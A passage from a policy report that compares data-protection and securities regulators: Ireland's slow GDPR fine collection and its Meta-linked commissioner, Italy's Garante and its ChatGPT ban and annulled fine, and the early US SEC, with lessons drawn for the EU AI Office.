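| 2023 | 1,551.8 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 652.1 | 0.04 |
| 2025 | 530.8 | 0.1 |
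| Total | 4,038.3 | 20.1 |

Press figures for single years differ from these. RTÉ (2026), for example, gives €815,000 collected for 2023, apparently because it counts money in the year it was collected, regardless of when the DPC imposed the fine.

One payment of €17 million by Meta makes up 85% of everything collected. Twitter is the only other large technology company to have paid, and the rest came mainly from banks, public bodies and small organisations. Since April, the fines on Google and Tinder and a €645,000 fine on the Irish health service have brought the total imposed to about €4.45 billion. The amount collected was still barely €20 million in September, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), or about 0.45% of the total imposed.

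Irish law explains most of this. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it. If the company does not appeal, the DPC must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. If it does, the DPC cannot collect the fine until the appeal ends. Of the 15 large inquiries, 13 are in litigation. Companies that appeal a European Commission fine under the AI Act will not get this automatic delay.

An unpaid fine still has some effect because the company may eventually have to pay it, but delay substantially reduces its cost. At a discount rate of 10%, €225 million paid five years late costs a company about €140 million in today's money, and the possibility of winning in court lowers the expected cost further. Meta also has a strong incentive to litigate. Its €1.2 billion fine equals more than fifty years of the DPC's 2022 budget, so even a slightly better chance of winning would justify almost any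 legal bill.

### National dependence and informal dealings

Foreign multinationals pay most of Ireland's corporation tax, and technology companies are among the largest of them. The solicitor Simon McGarr said other European authorities believed that Ireland regulates the industry lightly because it is so prominent in the economy (RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*). The suspicion predates the GDPR. In 2016 McGarr represented Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group that went to court arguing that the regulator was not independent of the government. He said the regulator's office was "structurally integrated" in the Department of Justice, The Journal reported.

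The government has conflicting interests, however. The DPC passes the fines it collects to the Irish treasury, so the state would receive more than €4 billion if the courts uphold its fines. Even a government that cared only about revenue might value the companies' continued presence more. There is no public evidence that ministers told the DPC to be lenient with anyone, and if they had, it would be hard to trace a few years of low fines to that instruction.

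Informal contacts are also hard to judge from outside. A regulator that supervises a handful of companies talks to them constantly, as the AI Office does. The best-documented informal practice is the amicable resolution of complaints. It is lawful, and the DPC publishes statistics on it. Critics can reasonably object on policy grounds to how often the DPC used it for complaints against the same eight companies, but that frequency doesn't show improper influence.

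Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture starts from a model of the public interest. The DPC is unusual because its fellow regulators' decisions provide something close to one. Those regulators applied the same law to the same facts and arrived at a fine on WhatsApp at least four and a half times higher than the DPC had proposed. It is therefore fairly well established that the DPC's early drafts leaned towards leniency. Nobody has shown that the companies caused this, and a regulator afraid of losing in court would have written similar drafts.

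### A commissioner from Meta

The government announced on 17 September 2025 that Niamh Sweeney would become the DPC's third commissioner. Her five-year term began on 13 October. She had been Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and then WhatsApp's director of public policy for Europe until October 2021 (PPC Land's *Former Meta executive becomes Data Protection Commissioner* (2025)). She was therefore working for WhatsApp when the DPC fined it €225 million. She later worked for the payments company Stripe and for Milltown Partners, a consultancy.

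More than 40 organisations protested against the appointment, including ICCL and noyb, the privacy group of the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. They argued that agreements with her former employers might prevent her from supervising those companies, and that she had continued to advocate for the platforms at Milltown. A rival candidate complained because the interview panel had included a lawyer who once worked for technology companies (Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*). ICCL also objected that the panel had no technical experts (Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025)). An open letter published by the European Centre for Press and Media Freedom called for a new selection process and an independent review of the first one (ECPMF's *Recent appointment of third commissioner at the Data Protection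 Commission*).

On 28 October ICCL filed a formal complaint with the European Commission. A spokesman replied that the Commission had no power to act on such appointments. Ryan answered that the Commission had already taken action against Belgium over similar conduct. The Irish Department of Justice, which oversaw the appointment process, was "fully satisfied" with it.

Sweeney responded to the criticism at the Washington conference. She said that some scrutiny was appropriate, and that on her first day the three commissioners agreed she would stay out of decisions about Meta and Stripe concerning matters that arose while she worked at those companies. For Meta, that period is 2015 to 2021. She also thinks regulators need more people who know the industry from the inside, and a former colleague made the same case in the Irish Examiner article *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital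 asset*.

The recusal is sensible but has two weaknesses. Meta companies account for nearly two-thirds of the value of all the fines the DPC has imposed, so Sweeney must stay out of much of its most important past work. The recusal also leaves unclear whether she would take part in a case about Meta's later conduct, such as its use of Europeans' public posts to train AI models. In November 2026 a group of UN experts wrote that previous private-sector work does not automatically compromise independence, but that selection panels should identify conflicts of interest before an appointment (Irish Legal News' *Independent data protection oversight and effective access to justice*). The commissioners settled Sweeney's recusal after she had started.

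She has shown no sign of leniency so far. She was one of the three commissioners who decided to fine Google €403 million, although most of the work on that case was done before her appointment. The government has evidently not changed its view of such appointments. In November 2026 it chose a former Twitter executive, Sinéad McSweeney, as online safety commissioner (The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State's next online safety commissioner* (2026)). McSweeney had taken Twitter to court and settled in 2022, so a former employee of a company will not necessarily favour it.

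### How much money, procedure and will explain

Limited funding explains much of the Commission's record in the first two or three years after 2018. An office with a budget of €4.7 million in 2016 could not have been ready to investigate Google and Facebook at once in 2018. Funding explains much less by 2021, when the budget had quadrupled. By 2022, France's regulator was completing far more investigations with about the same amount.

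Almost nobody has paid a fine because a court must confirm each one, a rule that the Irish parliament wrote and the DPC cannot change. Procedure explains less of the delay before a decision. In the WhatsApp case, the dispute with other authorities added eight months, while the DPC's own work took two years. The inquiry into the University of Limerick took more than six years and ended in a fine of €98,000. Because the university is a domestic public body, neither the Board nor a technology company's lawyers can account for that delay. Officials more likely put smaller cases aside while they worked on larger ones, which is a matter of management and staffing.

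A lack of will, or at least of boldness, explains why the DPC's early proposed fines were so low. It proposed a fraction of the final amount for WhatsApp and no fine at all for Meta's transfers, and both times other regulators had to insist on more. Its later drafts met less resistance. This change began before the government appointed any new commissioners, so corrections by the European Data Protection Board probably contributed more than new leadership did. Nobody can correct the AI Office in the same way, since the national authorities on the AI Act's own board can only advise it. The European Data Protection Board's power over the DPC also begins only when it receives a draft, and the Google and Tinder cases took more than six years to reach a decision.

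## Italy's data protection authority and the ChatGPT case

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT ten days after a fault in the chatbot exposed some users' data, whereas Ireland's regulator took more than six years to decide the Google and Tinder cases. The Garante was the first Western regulator to move against a large chatbot. OpenAI changed the product within a month, and the Garante later fined it €15 million. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine, ruling that the case fell under Ireland's jurisdiction.

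### A small staff, mostly lawyers

The Garante has enforced privacy law since 1997. Parliament elects its four-member board, which decides the cases the staff prepare. In the spring of 2023 the authority had about 140 staff, fewer than its counterparts in France and Spain, though its budget was well above the Irish regulator's. Most of the staff were lawyers, advised by a department for digital technology and security. Weeks after the ChatGPT order, a board member said the authority was looking for three AI advisers.

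The Garante could act before it hired those advisers because none of its main accusations required testing the model. A lawyer can tell from a website and an exchange of letters whether a company has published a privacy notice, asks users their age or can name a legal basis for its use of data.

In 2025 the Garante adopted 506 corrective measures and sanctions and collected €37.7 million in fines, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. That sum is nearly twice what Ireland collected in total from the fines it imposed between 2020 and 2025. Italian law helps by halving the fine for a company that obeys the Garante's orders and gives up its right to appeal. The targets also differ, with many of the heaviest Italian fines of 2025 going to energy companies for aggressive telemarketing. Such companies have less reason than Meta to spend years in court.

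### From the emergency order to the fine

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. According to Garante Privacy's later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante opened a case on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March its president signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

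The order covered more than the leak. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of six grounds, such as consent. The Garante also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people and that nothing stopped young children from using it. At the time OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment, so it had no lead authority and each national authority could act on its own territory.

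A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy and offered refunds to subscribers there, although the Garante had not told it to close the service.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. The company had to publish a notice explaining how it used data for training, and to base that training on consent or legitimate interest rather than its contract with users. It had to let people, including non-users, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased. It also had to ask users their age immediately, introduce an age-verification system by the end of September, and run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection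 Authority fine* (2026).

The investigation continued. The judgment that ended the case, Tribunale di Roma (2026), gives the dates of the other steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns to Italy |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante sends OpenAI formal charges |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's regulator recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
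| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 21 March 2025 | The Rome court suspends the fine |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annulls the whole decision |

The Garante found five breaches. OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 leak, had not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data, had informed people poorly, had no system to verify age, and had not carried out the information campaign. Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also questions the amount, which was close to the €20 million Clearview AI was fined for mass biometric surveillance, but considers the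 breaches difficult to contest.

### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI could have settled for €7.5 million, under a rule that lets companies pay half the fine, but it appealed in court on ten grounds. The appeal automatically suspended the public information campaign, and the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. Unlike an Irish appeal, an Italian appeal therefore ties up a company's money.

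The judge decided the case on the first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. The GDPR gives cross-border cases to the lead authority but does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. In a 2019 opinion, the European Data Protection Board held that any pending case passes to the authority of the country where the company has established itself, unless an authority has already taken a final decision.

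The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. It had sent Ireland its file on those and kept handling the breaches that OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024. It relied on a paragraph in which the Board wrote that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". A company's circumstances are more likely to change during a long breach, so the Board was describing the usual case and did not exclude others.

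Her second argument was that if jurisdiction depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew whether the authority could act. She added that other national authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland. The Garante's decision came too late, almost nine months after the Irish recognition. Each side bore its own costs because the question was new.

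The court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, questions whether Ireland can. It argues that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when the conduct took place in 2022 and 2023. If that is right, a company that breaks the law while launching a product across Europe can escape punishment by opening an office in Dublin before any authority reaches a decision.

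By contrast, the Board's opinion is that the new lead authority should continue the case it receives. But the opinion does not bind courts, and no court has tested it from the Irish side. In practice the difference may be small for some time, because Ireland has announced no penalty for ChatGPT's launch and its large inquiries are slow.

The commentary suggests that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question. Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation, could have referred it there, but the ordinary deadline for appealing to that court ran out in October 2026, and nobody has reported an appeal by the Garante.

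Under the judge's reasoning, the Garante would have kept the case if it had decided sooner. It had 322 days between the emergency order and the Irish recognition. It knew, or could have known, that OpenAI had set up an Irish company six days before the order. OpenAI answered the Garante's first questions on 19 May 2023, but the Garante did not send more until 6 October. A quicker decision might have failed on one of the other nine grounds, but it would have put the substance before a judge.

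### What the ban changed

The ban had more effect than the fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their conversations out of training, and begun to ask their age. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that these changes reached a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The age check relied on users to report their age truthfully, and the Garante's 2024 decision still faulted OpenAI for lacking a system to verify it.

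Two groups of economists used the ban as a natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of the software platform GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block also rose, which suggests that many users evaded it. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that the share prices of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. That is a very large effect for a four-week block that users could evade with a cheap virtual private network subscription, and the estimate rests on a few weeks of returns in one small market. Neither study measured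 the benefit to privacy, so they cannot show whether the ban was worthwhile.

The order also set off investigations elsewhere. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened cases in the spring of 2023, and in April the European Data Protection Board created a task force on ChatGPT to coordinate them. The task force's report of May 2024 offered only preliminary views. No authority apart from the Garante has published a final decision on the launch period. According to an account published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, an official from another country said shortly after the Italian fine that a decision on OpenAI from that country was ready and would appear soon, but it never did.

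Ireland's data protection regulator obtained changes without fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train Grok, and within weeks X permanently gave up the practice. As in Italy, the companies changed their behaviour when they faced an interruption, long before a regulator could have fined them.

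### Replika, DeepSeek and the later cases

Before the ChatGPT case, the Garante had acted against a smaller chatbot. On 2 February 2023 it barred Luka, the US maker of the companion app Replika, from processing Italian users' data, because it feared the app could harm children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, more than two years later, it fined Luka €5 million and found that the app's age check was still deficient. It also opened a second investigation into how Luka trained the model behind the app.

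The Garante used the same kind of order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, after the companies behind it said that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from the Italian versions of the main app stores, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an Italian company can still run one on its own computers. This serves the Garante's purpose well enough, since DeepSeek does not receive the data. But the case shows the limit of such orders. OpenAI negotiated because it wanted its Italian users back, but when DeepSeek did not negotiate, the Garante could only keep it out.

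DeepSeek had no EU establishment either. *Establish, Then Escape?* notes that about a dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel, and that under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could halt all of these investigations by opening an office in one EU country and having it recognised in time.

In 2025 the Garante also blocked Clothoff, a service that makes fake nude images of real people, and suspended facial recognition at Milan's Linate airport, which had stored the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive, according to Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*. In July 2026 it fined Character.AI, a US service on which users talk to invented characters, €158,000. The company had corrected some faults during the investigation, and the Garante ordered it to improve its age checks and make minors' accounts private by default,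 according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The orders probably matter more than a fine of that size to a company that serves users worldwide.

### The inquiry into the board

In the autumn of 2025, *Report*, an investigative programme on the public broadcaster RAI, aired allegations against the Garante's board. RAI and the Garante were already in conflict over a €150,000 fine, which the Garante had imposed because the programme broadcast a recording involving a former minister. The Rome court later annulled that fine as well.

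The most serious allegation concerned Meta's first smart glasses, for which the authority's staff had proposed a fine of €44 million. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Garante-Report, clash over Meta glasses*, the programme reported that a board member, Agostino Ghiglia, met Meta's head of institutional relations in Italy in October 2024, before the board decided on the fine, and that the board then rejected the proposal. The programme's presenter, quoted by LaPresse (2026), said the authority had failed to impose a fine of about €40 million.

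On 15 January 2026 the finance police searched the authority's headquarters. Rome prosecutors were investigating all four board members over alleged excessive spending and possible corruption behind the board's decisions, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe* (2026). Cimmarusti's *Searches at the Garante della Privacy* reports that they were also examining the board's relations with ITA Airways, the national airline. The president, Pasquale Stanzione, said he was "absolutely serene". The board denied involvement in the alleged offences, expressed confidence in the judiciary and ruled out resigning. But one member, Guido Scorza, resigned soon afterwards, mainly, he said, out of respect for the people who had built the authority.

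The Garante has also denied press reports that all four of its members entered its offices with outsiders on 1 November 2025 and that the outsiders stayed all night. It said that only Scorza went in, alone, for a few minutes that morning (Garante Privacy, 2025).

In June 2026 Italy's Court of Auditors, which can make officials repay public money, claimed about €11,000 from the four for 2021. It questioned taxi receipts that gave no route and butcher's shop purchases that the president had charged to the authority. The criminal inquiry, still under way at the time, covered much larger sums. According to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026), investigators believe the board's costs rose by 46% between 2021 and 2024 and are looking at a trip to Japan that cost about €80,000. No court has yet ruled on any of these accusations.

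By Carpenter and Moss's test, only the Meta allegation comes close to capture. The staff's proposal roughly indicates what the law required, and the alleged outcome departed from it in the company's favour. But rejecting staff proposals is part of a board's job, and a meeting shortly before a decision does not prove that the company caused it. The claims about taxis and hotels, if true, describe a misuse of public money and are little evidence of industry influence. They also do not fit the authority's record on AI, which is the most severe in Europe.

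The affair has harmed the authority, whatever the courts decide. Parliament had still not replaced Scorza in July 2026, when Stanzione told it that filling the vacancy was urgent. Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026) argues that the GDPR has a structural weakness, because it protects authorities from governments but provides little outside control over how they behave. In Italy, that control came late, from journalists, prosecutors and auditors. Spain's AI agency has the opposite problem, since its ministry can control it rather too easily.

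### Speed and the risk of losing in court

The Garante reversed the usual order of the enforcement pyramid by starting with one of its harshest measures, an immediate ban, and moving to negotiation 12 days later. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect an agency that opens this way to lose the company's goodwill, but OpenAI cooperated. The ban was temporary and the conditions for ending it were specific, so the company knew what it would gain by complying.

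The Rome court annulled the Garante's decision because the authority took 19 months to move from its emergency order to a final decision, not because it had issued the order in haste. OpenAI complied with the order and went to court only over the fine and the later campaign. A slower and more careful authority can also lose in court. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine imposed on Amazon in 2021 because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely upheld the findings that Amazon had broken the rules.

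The Garante could have handed its whole file to Ireland in February 2024, as other authorities did. It would then have avoided defeat in court and had a better legal reputation. But Europe would have had no decision on how the best-known chatbot was launched, not even one that lasted only 16 months. Whether the decision was worth the defeat depends on what companies learned. They learned that the Garante can remove a product from the Italian market in a day, and also that a company with good lawyers and an office in Ireland can escape its fines. In the compliance formula, the defeat lowered p for fines but did not reduce the threat of interruption.

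That threat is weaker now for any company with a recognised EU base, because the Garante's emergency orders against it lapse after three months at most. Italy's supreme court has meanwhile made the Garante's decisions somewhat safer by ruling in 2026 that the 120 days the authority has to bring charges start only when it has completed its investigation, as NT+ Diritto's *Sanzioni privacy, il termine di 120 giorni inizia dalla piena conoscenza* explains. The ruling protects the authority from missing the deadline when an investigation is slow, but it would not have saved the OpenAI fine.

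The AI Office cannot lose a case in this way, because no national authority competes with it over general-purpose models. But its first cases may also depend on a preliminary question, whether the research exemption covers an escaped model. A court could annul a fine on that question alone, without considering whether the company had managed its risks. The Garante's experience suggests that an agency should get such a question before a judge early, preferably in a case where it has already obtained the changes it wanted.

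## The US Securities and Exchange Commission in its first five years

The Garante lost its ChatGPT case on a question of jurisdiction that OpenAI's lawyers had raised. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the sale and trading of shares and bonds, lost a comparable case in 1936, when it was less than two years old. In 1938 it won a far more important case, for which it had chosen the defendant, the legal question and, to some extent, the timing. Historians generally count the SEC among the most successful agencies of its era, though economists dispute how much it helped investors.

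### Why people expected Wall Street to win

After the crash of 1929, Senate hearings led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora showed how bankers and traders had misled the public. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to register new securities and disclose the facts an investor would need. The Federal Trade Commission ran that system for its first 15 months. In June 1934 the Securities Exchange Act extended regulation to the stock exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with five commissioners, to administer both laws. The SEC could judge whether a seller had told the truth about a security, but not whether the security was a good investment.

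The industry seemed likely both to fight the new agency and to take it over. Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, had led the campaign against the 1934 bill, and many reputable companies were reluctant to issue securities under the new rules. Then President Roosevelt chose Joseph Kennedy, a rich stock market speculator, as the first chairman. The year before, according to Washington Monthly, Kennedy had made $60,000 from a deceptive trading scheme, and Roosevelt's own supporters thought he could not be trusted to police Wall Street. Roosevelt joked that it takes a thief to catch one. Diana Henriques writes in Financial History (2023) that Kennedy was also too rich to be easily tempted and that Wall Street had never regarded him as one of its own.

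### Experienced officials and eager recruits

One of the commissioners, James Landis, was a law professor who had helped write the 1933 Act and administer it at the FTC. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, he brought his most valuable assistants with him to the SEC. One of them, Baldwin Bane, soon ran the division that examined companies' registration statements. The SEC began with 1,093 registration statements on file, $264,337 from the FTC and officials who had already administered the Act.

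The SEC had a staff of 696, including four commissioners, in June 1935 and about $1.5 million to spend for the year, according to its first annual report (SEC, 1936). Employees had worked more than 72,000 hours of overtime, an average of over 100 hours each.

The SEC had plenty of recruits because the Depression had left private firms with few jobs to offer and young people wanted to take part in the New Deal. Many of its lawyers and accountants were Irish or Jewish, and the firms they policed might have refused to hire them. The SEC Historical Society believes that this strengthened their commitment. It may also have kept them from seeing problems as the industry did, although some later took jobs there. Time reported that Kennedy placed men from Wall Street beside New Dealers with little experience of the business, so that each group would keep an eye on the other.

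### Cooperation under Kennedy and Landis

Kennedy's first task was to persuade companies to raise money again. His staff simplified the registration forms, especially for established corporations, and answered many questions about what the law required. Companies raised $569 million in the first half of 1935, up from $201 million a year earlier, according to Time's *Reform & Realism*. The economy was recovering, so the SEC was not solely responsible for the increase, but the figures made it hard to argue that disclosure would stop companies from raising money.

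With fewer than 700 people, the SEC could not watch every broker, so it made the stock exchanges its first-line enforcers. To register, an exchange had to promise to enforce the law against its members and discipline those who broke it. The SEC investigated two New York exchanges that had applied to register, and both stopped trading in securities. It recommended model trading rules to the others, and by June 1935 sixteen exchanges had adopted them, some in modified form.

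The SEC also relied on accountants, because the 1933 Act required an independent accountant to certify a company's financial statements. The SEC's examiners then checked those statements. A large utility group, for example, reported surpluses of about $123 million and explained its improper accounting practices only in many pages of footnotes. The examiners made the company calculate the footnotes' effect in dollars, which reduced its assets by $153 million and turned the surplus into a deficit of $30 million.

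Landis succeeded Kennedy in September 1935 and continued to let the exchanges regulate themselves. Time's *Intellectual on the Spot* judged that he had used his powers only against gross manipulators. In New York, self-regulation left Whitney's allies in charge. An observer in the summer of 1937 might reasonably have concluded that the SEC had become too comfortable with the largest exchange.

### Douglas, Whitney and the New York Stock Exchange

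William O. Douglas, another law professor, became chairman in September 1937. He described the government's role as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoping never to use it. After private talks with the Exchange failed, he publicly asked it on 23 November to reorganise. The Exchange appointed a committee under Carle Conway, chairman of the Continental Can Company. In January 1938 the committee called the exchanges public institutions and proposed replacing the old administration with a modern one.

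On 8 March 1938 the Exchange suspended Whitney's brokerage firm for insolvency. Whitney was no longer president but still led the members who opposed reform. He had been stealing customers' securities since 1926. Nine days after the suspension, the members voted for a new constitution that gave the Exchange a salaried president who could not be a member, gave the public seats on its board and cut its standing committees from 17 to 7 (SEC, 1938). In April a judge sentenced Whitney to between five and ten years in prison.

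Conway's committee had finished its reform plan six weeks before the scandal, which discredited the people most likely to block the plan. The scandal also embarrassed the SEC, because Whitney's firm had been insolvent for at least three and a half years, almost as long as the SEC had existed, and neither the SEC nor the Exchange had noticed.

The Exchange went on to limit brokers' debts to 15 times their capital and, with some exceptions, stopped firms that served the public from speculating with borrowed money. It resisted the SEC's most ambitious idea, a central bank for brokers that would hold customers' money and securities, which the SEC estimated at more than $3 billion. Robert Hutchins, one of the new public governors, resigned in December 1938 after the Exchange decided to take no further action against partners of a member firm who had known about Whitney and kept quiet. In its fifth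 annual report, the SEC complained that the exchanges had still not put adequate protections for customers in place (SEC, 1940). Self-policing produced results mainly where the SEC was ready to write its own rules.

### The enforcement record

The SEC had no power to fine anyone. Its examiners sent a company a letter listing the faults in its registration statement, and if the company did not correct them, the SEC could issue a stop order to block the sale. It could also ask a court for an injunction, revoke a broker's registration, or refer a case to the Justice Department for prosecution.

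| Measure | By June 1935 | By June 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Security issues stopped | 42 | 119 |
| Suits for injunctions | 22 | 312 |
| Firms and people permanently enjoined | 32 | 657 |
| Cases referred for prosecution | 30 | 158 |
| Defendants convicted | no figure | 403 |

The first column covers about ten months and leaves out three suits and 49 stop or refusal orders that the SEC inherited from the FTC. If the two counts of stopped issues are comparable, more than a third of the five-year total came in those first months. This early concentration could reflect deterrence, or the SEC may have been clearing a backlog of bad offerings.

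Most of the defendants were swindlers, whom respectable bankers had no wish to defend. One group, the Universal Order of Plenocrats, promised its members an increase of 30% a year from the natural resources of the earth but paid them out of later members' contributions. Cases like this gave the SEC's lawyers practice in court at little political risk. The cases also settled points of procedure. In 1935 a New York judge dismissed a suit against Robert Collier & Co. because the SEC had used its own lawyers instead of the Justice Department's. An appeals court reversed the ruling, and the defendants eventually consented to an injunction and returned $50,000 to subscribers.

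### A case the SEC did not choose well

J. Edward Jones, a New York dealer in oil royalties, filed a registration statement in May 1935. The SEC suspected false statements in it, began proceedings for a stop order and summoned Jones to testify. Jones tried to withdraw the statement and refused to appear. The SEC won in the lower courts, but in April 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three in *Jones v. SEC*. The majority held that Jones had a right to withdraw the statement, that his withdrawal ended the proceeding, and that the summons had therefore lapsed. It compared the SEC's conduct to that of the Star Chamber, the English court notorious for its abuses.

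The Supreme Court left the Securities Act standing. But the SEC had brought its first case before a hostile Court over a registration under which nobody had yet bought securities, so it appeared to be pursuing a man for the sake of it rather than protecting investors.

### The test case it selected

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of August 1935 required the companies that controlled most of the country's gas and electricity suppliers through layers of shareholdings to register with the SEC. It also gave the SEC power to break up groups that served no useful purpose. Opponents called this power the "death sentence". According to the SEC Historical Society, Kennedy had warned Roosevelt that it would expose the SEC to more pressure than it might be able to withstand. More than 100 companies sued in 13 federal courts.

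The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* describes how the SEC responded. Landis chose Electric Bond and Share as the test case. It was the second-largest utility group in the country and operated in 31 states, so it could hardly deny doing business across state lines. The SEC's lawyers asked the courts to rule only on the duty to register, the least controversial part of the Act. They also tried to slow the case down, hoping that at least one of the four justices most hostile to the New Deal would retire.

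The company wanted a ruling on the whole Act and filed a counterclaim against it. In its brief to the Supreme Court, quoted by Time, it complained that the government was trying to avoid a test of the provisions that mattered. The two sides agreed on a statement of facts of about 2,000 pages, so the courts had no disputes over evidence to settle. The SEC won in the district court in January 1937 and in the appeal court that November. On 28 March 1938 the Supreme Court upheld the duty to register by six votes to one and declined to consider "a variety of hypothetical controversies which may never become real".

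Two of the hostile justices had retired by then. The SEC could not have foreseen these retirements, or that another justice would become more sympathetic to regulation, so the result was partly luck. The delay left much of the industry unregistered for more than two years. Registration then rose quickly, from 36 groups to 55 in the year to June 1938, and the value of their assets more than tripled.

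The SEC used its new position cautiously. Douglas wrote to the heads of the holding companies asking them to propose their own reorganisations, and by June 1939 the SEC had approved plans from six companies. The Supreme Court did not uphold the SEC's power to break up groups until 1946.

In the SEC's first five years, companies and individuals asked appeal courts to review 49 of its orders. The SEC could claim that courts had almost always sustained it, since they had overturned only one order, though they had affirmed only two. Seven petitions were pending, and the other 39 had been withdrawn or dismissed. The record shows that few opponents thought a court fight worth finishing, which may matter more for credibility than a long list of victories.

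### Did investors gain?

McCraw (1982), in *With consent of the governed*, credits the SEC's success largely to the strategy of Kennedy, Landis and Douglas. Joel Seligman, who wrote the standard history of the SEC, also rates its early years highly and argues that investors needed compulsory disclosure because companies had withheld or distorted so much before 1933. Both judge the SEC by what it did and how contemporaries regarded it, whereas economists asked whether people who bought securities did better as a result.

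In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, Stigler (1964) compared new shares issued in 1923–28 with those issued in 1949–55. He reasoned that buyers should have done better in the later period if the SEC had kept bad securities off the market. He measured each share's price against the market for five years after its issue and concluded that new shares were generally a poor buy in both periods. Jackson (2024) calls the article a turning point in how academics saw the SEC.

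Irwin Friend and Edward Herman found errors in Stigler's data. After they corrected the errors, the later issues did better than the earlier ones in each of the five years, according to an article in ProMarket. Stigler's own recalculation showed the later issues ahead in four of the five. The differences might still be due to chance or to other changes between the 1920s and the 1950s. The comparison also can't show what the SEC achieved under its founders, because it omits the 1930s.

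In a 1973 study in the American Economic Review that covered these years, George Benston noted that most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published balance sheets before 1934, and about three-fifths also published their sales. If compulsory disclosure helped investors, the 1934 Act should have had a larger effect on the shares of companies that had not previously published their sales. Benston found no such difference. According to a Cato Institute article, the economist Gregg Jarrell also concluded that the 1933 Act did not benefit buyers in the 1930s.

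One reply is that published figures can be false. The utility group with the $153 million adjustment had published a balance sheet, but hardly any investor could have understood it. Benston's method would also miss any benefit that all companies shared, such as greater public trust in the market. Studies of returns also leave out the frauds that the SEC prevented, because an issue it stopped has no later price.

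The best evidence that disclosure rules benefit investors comes from 1964, when Congress extended them to larger companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. According to a second Cato Institute article, shares in the companies that newly had to comply with all of the rules rose 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of similar listed companies. So it is plausible that disclosure helped investors in the 1930s too, but the studies that examined that decade directly did not find that it did. The SEC's early record is strong evidence that it became a capable and respected agency, but much weaker evidence that it made investors richer.

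### What an AI agency cannot copy

The SEC hired during the Depression, whereas the AI Office has to compete with much richer employers. The SEC also inherited a working system from the FTC, an advantage AESIA lacked.

Wall Street also needed the SEC more than AI companies need their supervisors. Investors had lost confidence, and a company could not offer securities to the public without registering them. Time's *Registration Without Surrender* describes Landis reminding the utilities that they could borrow cheaply if they registered. AI companies can sell their models without the AI Office's prior approval, so they gain less by cooperating early.

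The SEC's first-line enforcers were stock exchanges and accountants, and AI has no close equivalent to either. An exchange could expel a member, ending its business there, and an accountant could lose their professional licence. The Code of Practice gives its signatories no power to discipline one another, and independent evaluators often depend on model makers for access.

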